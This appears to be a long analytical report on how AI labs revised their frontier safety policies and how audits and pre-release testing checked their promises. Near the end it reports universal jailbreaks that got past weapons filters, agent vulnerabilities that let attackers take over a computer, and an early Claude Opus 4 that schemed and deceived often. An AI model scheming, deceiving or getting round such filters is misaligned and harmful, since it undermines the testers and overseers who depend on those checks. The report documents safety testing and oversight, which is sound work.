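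Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It had dropped the duty to define ASL-4 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard within two months of when either would have applied. The absorption account predicts both changes. The other additions in v2.1 count against that account, but v2.2 only loosened the policy. Karnofsky's explanation also makes it less convincing that Anthropic was simply correcting its threat model, because Anthropic probably couldn't have met the old standard on time.

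### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

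The split between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself matters most for the strongest models. For AI that could dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing weights. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and improve its search for jailbreaks. These steps could reduce risk, but Anthropic can take all of them without meeting the standard it recommends.

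Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any existing safeguard. But it gave up future protection, including the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short.

Anthropic also raised a threshold when its models were very close to it. Version 2 required an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This document had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with Anthropic's old definition of the next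 level up, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

This is the clearest case of a lab loosening its terms just before they would apply. Still, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for its strongest new models without waiting for them to reach the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Its new Risk Reports cover the risk of sabotage from every model it has released. Anthropic kept much of the analysis but removed the obligation to show that the risk was acceptable.

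Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover publicly released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, estimate the danger that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify it. If that justification depends heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

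Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. It says openly that these are not hard commitments.

Version 3.0 requires external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that meets the new AI research threshold) and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders can't assess the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they can't stop a release.

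### When Anthropic would still wait

Version 3.0 does contain commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. Suppose Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model.

- If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it will match the best of their protections as far as it can judge them, and delay if it has to.

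If two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them is careless, neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay. The first doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one careless rival is enough to rule it out. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but not necessarily to delay for it.

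This closely resembles the racing model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has also changed. Anthropic used to promise strong protection but allowed itself to lower it if competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker protection and will raise it if competitors are careful or far behind. As a result, when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, the weaker promise stays in force instead of the stronger one.

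### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. In the first revision, v3.1, dated 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In the second, v3.2, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the choice of reviewers.

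Version 3.3, in May, lowered the level of harm in the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons but raised the level of help a model must be able to give. In February, a model had to help well-supported teams "significantly" towards weapons far worse than COVID-19. Harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but the model must be able to replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model might therefore meet either version of the threshold without meeting the other.

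Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, revised the AI research threshold again. Anthropic's models now meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

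Anthropic also clarified that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere, since there would then be less reason to expect runaway acceleration. That may be a sensible way to define the danger. But Anthropic also uses this threshold to decide when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when the promised delays could apply and when redactions lead to compulsory outside review. Each change that makes the threshold harder to meet postpones those duties.

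Fewer Anthropic employees are now entitled to see an unredacted Risk Report. Version 3.0 required the company to share it with all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 requires sharing it with at least 200 people and giving the rest a lightly redacted copy. However, Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used four risk grades to limit both release and further development. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced these to two thresholds, High and Critical. It could release a model that reached High once the safeguards were good enough, but would halt development of one that reached Critical until it had worked out what safeguards that level needed. It also removed persuasion from the risks it tracked.

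The 2025 version also added a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer, which set a minimum, but only relative to that rival. If the rival's safety level in the racing model is 0.2, OpenAI could go down to just above 0.2, provided it thought the overall risk would hardly change.

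Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 said that if a model approached a critical capability before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or use other protocols to keep the model from reaching that capability without them. The February 2025 version added that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone uses them. The company presented those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later. The labs differed on which risks to track. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

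Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. In it, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and no safeguard could prevent this. The word "uniquely" has the same effect as a competitor clause, because a model does not cross the threshold if it adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

| Policy | Pause | Effect of rivals | External review | Publication |
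|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v1.0, 2023 | If the next level's safeguards are not ready | Exception in an extreme emergency | No general duty | Test results where possible |
| Anthropic v2.0 to v2.2, 2024–25 | As before | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Experts comment on assessments | Overviews of capability and safeguard reports |
| Anthropic v3.0, February 2026 | No general promise | Delays only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals are careful | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Risk Reports every 3–6 months, and a Roadmap |
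| Anthropic v3.4, July 2026 | As in v3.0, with freedom to pause in other cases | As in v3.0 | Also if the Trust asks | As in v3.0, and must disclose redactions |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No release above medium, no further development above high | No clause | Audits at intervals OpenAI sets | No fixed public report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halts Critical development until it has specified safeguards | May lower requirements, but must stay above the rival | Tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Results and reasoning for major releases |
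| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Hold, or other protocols | No clause | To be explored | No fixed duty |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Release waits for internal approval of a safety case | Adoption may depend on other labs | Optional | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, 2025 | Stops development at the critical threshold | Only a unique contribution to an attack counts | Experts help identify threats | Model cards and papers, no fixed schedule |

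Between October 2024 and April 2025, all four labs made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. This is much weaker evidence for absorption than four independent decisions would be, because the labs read one another's policies and faced the same competition. Reformers would also have expected something like METR's exception, but none of the labs promised the blunt public admission that METR had attached to it. Anthropic comes fairly close in v3.0, where it says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms and report what it has done to get governments to act.

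### Whether Anthropic promised to pause alone

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally. It could suspend that promise only in an extreme emergency, not because of ordinary competition. After October 2024, a rival's carelessness could release Anthropic from the promise, but the executive summary did not mention this condition.

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had committed under the old policy to keep risk at acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overstates the commitment, because version 2 included an exception, but it is hard to argue that outsiders imagined the promise when Anthropic itself describes it this way.

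Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy. This is true, and Christiano had pointed it out in 2023. It was a good reason not to rely on the promise completely, but Anthropic was still committed to it unless the board withdrew it. Anthropic's staff had also encouraged people to rely on it. One long-standing critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

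### The quarrel over version 3.0

Anthropic's argument for the change starts with a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, it says, the careless developers set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. A policy that made a careful lab fall behind could therefore increase the total risk.

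The racing model does not fully support Anthropic's conclusion. In the model, a leading lab that pledges more safety than its lead allows loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls. To reach its conclusion, Anthropic must also assume either that rivals would be careless no matter how much competition they faced, or that its own place at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. Both could be true, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing the second.

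The announcement also gives reasons that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other labs to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, governments were putting competitiveness first. The RAND report Anthropic relied on for security levels had also judged that the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, was currently impossible to reach. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

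Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy gave the company bad incentives. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company either to pause, perhaps for years, or to attempt security it had no realistic way of achieving, and he thought this put pressure on the people who assessed the risk. He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main aim of such policies. He argued that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can tie a company to measures that no longer help.

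The incentive problem he describes is a serious one for if-then commitments in general. The more burdensome a commitment is, the more a lab gains by deciding that the condition that triggers it has not been met. Anthropic could just as well have addressed this by letting somebody else decide, but under version 3.0 it still makes that judgement itself.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the text. They regretted the loss of the commitment to pause, because it had made releasing an unsafe model more embarrassing and because an actual pause would have been a powerful warning. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly for covering internal models, and worried that other labs would weaken their own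 commitments without publishing similar reports. They also thought that Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to campaign much harder for regulation.

In its October Roadmap, Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a unilateral promise of sorts, though he made it in an essay and attached no test to it.

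Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, saw v3.0 as a breach of trust. People had joined Anthropic, or defended it, partly because of a promise that it withdrew before keeping it could require a sacrifice, and critics asked why anyone should expect the replacements to last longer. Karnofsky replied that people should judge changes on their merits and not treat every revision as dishonourable. That advice suits a research plan better than a commitment, which is valuable because it holds even when the company would rather do something else.

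By December Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had a wider objection, which he set out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic wants to lead so that other labs copy its safety practices, but he argues that its lead also makes them race faster towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the faster race. He does grant that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

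The third check is whether retreats follow rivals' moves, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic wrote in v3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. So competition explains the retreat, but no particular release by a rival seems to have caused it. Anthropic also didn't use its existing exception, which would have required it to show that a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

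### Policy texts and the labs' conduct

None of these comparisons can show whether a lab became less careful, because a lab can follow a weak policy strictly or ignore a strong one. In 2024 Anthropic fell short of its stricter rules and then relaxed them, which brought the written policy closer to what it was already doing. Some of its new duties have produced results. In August it published a long *Risk Report* (2026) with a section on changes to the policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal, which it set and judged itself, almost three months early. To meet it, Anthropic built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks and compared it with the outside hackers it pays to find them.

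Anthropic has also acted more cautiously than v3.0 might suggest. On 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of the next one by six weeks. He described the postponement as a proactive step, not a response to a safety or security risk. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and it chose the terms and length of this pause itself.

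## Audits of whether promises were kept

An auditor checks whether companies kept their promises by listing the promises, looking for evidence on each one and adding up the results. Researchers and campaigners have audited promises that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, as well as the labs' safety practices in general.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to make eight voluntary commitments. Eight more signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

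The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported security flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They said they would publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. None of these promises required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

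Many of the promises were loosely worded. The companies promised to release model weights only when they intended to, but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that they didn't explain how they would decide. Meta, which let anyone download some of its most advanced models, could keep this promise without changing anything. The first version of the promises also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than a company's own best.

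Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. In the seventh, for example, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and manage AI's risks proactively so that people can enjoy its benefits. Each of the first four promises became an indicator, but the last has no indicator of its own and would be hard to judge with a yes or no.

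The team then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They searched by hand, used an AI search tool to find more documents, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They judged each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 decisions in all.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, or four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Apple's score needs some allowance because it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while most of the others had signed at least fifteen months before.

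The team scored an indicator 1 if it found enough published evidence that the company had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if it did not. A company that scored 0 may have broken its promise, but it may also have kept it privately or published something that the search missed. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek, a company outside this group, reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not disclose the results. An auditor relying only on public evidence could not distinguish DeepSeek from a company that had run no such tests.

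This matters most for the study's worst result, an average of 17 per cent for model-weight security. Three indicators cover that commitment: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Across the sixteen companies, that makes 48 scores, of which about eight were 1s. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of them, so the other eleven companies scored zero.

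A company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it guards its weights, and some of the eleven hardly develop models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The 17 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how easy the weights are to steal. Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 is better evidence.

The overall percentages also depend on how many indicators each commitment has, such as seven for public reporting and three for weight security. If every indicator counts equally, as seems likely from the totals, a company could do nothing to protect its weights and still score 90 per cent.

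Companies did not always answer outsiders' questions quickly. In December 2024, seventeen months after Amazon signed its commitments, someone emailed its press office to ask for a statement on its progress. An Amazon manager replied that the company was still waiting for information because of unexpected absences, according to emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute.

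### The Seoul commitments and Google's late report

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set, a more demanding commitment than any in the White House list.

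METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, including xAI, which had published only a draft. All twelve were Seoul signatories. Williams and Freund also counted twelve for 2026, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently still published nothing a year after the deadline. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among the signatories missing from METR's list.

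These counts became harder to interpret in January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that it requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Publishing a framework is therefore no longer evidence that a lab covered by the law keeps voluntary promises. Reformers can reasonably count the law as a success, since it makes companies do what the more careful labs were already doing. But companies still write their own frameworks, which is the weakness Campos predicted.

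The signatories kept wide discretion over how to meet their commitments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes their agreement to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". The full text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, also says that their approaches may evolve, provided they explain the changes publicly. A lab can therefore weaken its framework without breaking this part of the agreement. Anthropic publishes a changelog with reasons, so an auditor would have to find that it kept this commitment even when it dropped its pledge to pause.

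The best-known accusation of a broken promise is against Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card, the document that reports on a model's safety, about three weeks later. Critics said the card was late and contained little detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

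The disagreement is about when a model counts as released. If an experimental version doesn't count, Google could publish its report later and still be on time. The critics have the stronger argument, because the public could already use the model, and any danger would have come from what it could do, whatever Google called it. The breach, if it was one, was fairly small, and a yes-or-no indicator would miss it, because an auditor who checked at the end of April would have found a report and marked the promise as kept.

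### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices, including practices they never promised to adopt. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

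The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The table shows overall grades from the institute's scorecards of July 2025 and July 2026, with the scores in brackets where available. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
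|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Small movements in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 after scoring 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year. The institute also changed the indicators between editions, so a company's grade could move without any change in its conduct.

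Existential safety was the weakest area. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for it, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers gave the companies some credit for research on how models work internally and for monitoring their written reasoning, but thought none of this would contain a sufficiently capable system. The December 2025 edition had similarly found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling the superintelligence it was trying to build, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

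The July 2026 reviewers also found that the four companies leading the table, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026, yet its overall score was 0.02 higher that July than a year earlier. The score combines 37 indicators, so dropping one promise, even an important one, can easily have little effect on the total.

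Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent voices on the subject. That is good reason for caution about the low marks for existential safety, since reviewers have to judge whether a plan would work on a system that doesn't exist yet. It matters less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

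Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises its approach of publishing model weights and letting customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. It also argued that there is a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral is right that an auditor who looks only at the developer will miss safeguards that customers add. But customers can also remove safeguards, and customers' controls don't stop someone else from downloading the weights to cause harm. The argument also doesn't explain why Mistral had no published framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

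### What the scores can and cannot measure

Wang and colleagues and the institute's reviewers both find that the leading labs score far above the other companies but still have serious shortcomings. Their findings are compatible with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which concludes that responsible practice across the industry is growing unevenly and more slowly than the use of AI.

Both methods also reward companies for talking about what they do. In 2026, the five companies that answered the institute's survey all ranked above the four that ignored it. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself have raised their grades. The Index also grades information sharing as a separate area, where Anthropic earned a B+, its best mark.

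Neither audit shows whether engagement made any lab safer. Measuring that would require knowing what the companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues asked their AI search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. OpenAI, for instance, had paid outsiders to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it that March. The team recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, partly so that the public can tell whether signing changed anything.

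A comparison with companies that made no promise would help isolate the effect of signing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the signatories' average rose from 40 to 53 per cent after they signed, while the average for similar companies that signed nothing rose from 30 to 40. Signing would then account for about 3 of the 13 points, provided that both groups would otherwise have improved equally. The audits contain no such comparison. Even if they did, it would leave out whatever safety staff, funders and advisers had achieved by other means.

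The audits are also poor evidence on absorption, because most of the promises they cover, such as publishing reports and setting up bug bounties, are so easy to keep that both sides would expect labs to do so. The finding about pause pledges is more useful, but it repeats what the policy texts already showed and should not count twice. The most burdensome Seoul promise is to hold back a model whose risks a company can't contain. No audit has checked whether any model has met that condition, and an outsider with only public documents could hardly do so.

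### The Accord of September 2026

The next set of promises to audit dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

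- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an external auditor or evaluator check it independently;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets no consequences for a breach. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that it says companies "should" implement the controls, although the signatories also say they are committed to them. She sees the support for outside auditors as a real change,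 because Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best able to do the audits.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies could still define for themselves what counts as safety. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, was more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the framework "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open.

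CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials from the White House's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates. An auditor can use these dates to turn the Accord into indicators, much as Wang and colleagues did with the earlier commitments.

| Promise | Date | Public evidence that would count | What it would leave open |
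|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The team's existence and remit | Whether managers have to act on its findings |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and terms | How much it can see and publish |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement | Whether the controls work |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves | Whether they are strict enough |
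| Board committee reviews compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | A statement that it met | What it concluded |

The deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when the White House arranged no way of checking progress. But the auditor's reports go to the company's board, and neither the four points nor the December milestones require anyone to publish them. Since the companies only "aim" to hold the January board meetings, a company that misses the date hasn't clearly broken a promise.

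Meeting these deadlines would be weak evidence that reform works, while missing them would be stronger evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a lab has a 95 per cent chance of hiring an auditor on time if reform works, and still an 85 per cent chance if labs absorb reforms, because hiring one is cheap. For someone who starts with even odds, an auditor hired on time would lower the probability of absorption from 50 to about 47 per cent, and a missed deadline would raise it to 75. These percentages are also invented, but any plausible ones would give a similarly lopsided result for a promise this easy to keep.

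A second agreement contains at least one promise that would be harder to keep. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut their systems down when things go wrong. Shutting down a product that customers depend on would cost a company far more than hiring an auditor. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the agreement.

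## What became of outside testing before release

Auditors who work from public documents can't see the tests a lab runs in private. Some labs give outside testers more access by letting them use a model before its release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The history of this testing bears mainly on the fourth check, whether outsiders gain any power to block a release.

### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

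At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies and a group of governments that did not include China agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The chair's statement set no deadlines, did not specify which models the companies would hand over, and had no legal force.

Britain had just set up the institute now called UK AISI, but AI companies were under little obligation to let it test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic had released new models in March without giving the institute access first, and OpenAI and Meta had not granted access to the models they were about to release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Politico also found that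 American companies feared other countries might demand whatever access Britain got.

Taken alone, these events would be a good example of absorption. But in June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it, and UK AISI shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute. That August the US institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which both companies promised it access to major new models before and after release.

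The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its skill in biology, hacking and software development, and found that most of the publicly available jailbreaks they tried got past its refusals. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. Anthropic's policy did not yet require this model to resist determined attackers, so the company had not broken a promise. The institutes published a similar joint report on OpenAI's o1 that December, also after its release.

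### What testers receive and what they can do with it

A tester who asks a finished model to write malware will probably get a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model could have written it. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and a version with them, to measure how hard they are to get around. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a government announcement from May 2026, notes that developers frequently supply models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons that they could not share with a company.

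Testing safeguards takes patience, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once. A brief test might record nine refusals out of ten and miss this risk. Testers particularly look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on almost any forbidden question, because one attacker can find one and share it with everyone else.

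Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find out whether it made a serious mistake on the way, testers have to read every step it took, so they need the full logs as well as access to the model.

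The time allowed for testing has varied a lot. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. METR got early versions of OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before the model's release that month, and warned that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time with simple tools.

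Outside testers also usually need the lab's permission to publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR gave up some control over what it could tell people in exchange for learning more than it could have from the public product. Government testers have a different problem, because their own superiors can stop them from publishing.

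None of these groups can block a release. They can warn the lab and perhaps the public, and a lab that ignores the warning risks embarrassment. The testers have reached the middle of the scale of outside influence set out earlier, which runs from reading a lab's report to stopping a launch.

### Safeguards that changed and launches that did not wait

Testers have nevertheless found faults that labs later fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections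 against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters.

Anthropic made a larger change after it gave both government institutes early versions of the filters it was building to catch questions about dangerous weapons. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised its requests to get past those particular filters. Anthropic says this led it to restructure the safeguards rather than fix a single vulnerability. All these accounts come from the labs, which choose which successes to publicise, but they are specific and describe weaknesses the companies had little reason to invent.

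In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice when it released a later version that May, and said that the version Apollo tested had a training problem that it had since addressed. Apollo's advice concerned a real launch, so it is better evidence of influence than a seat on a committee, but Anthropic decided for itself when the problem was fixed.

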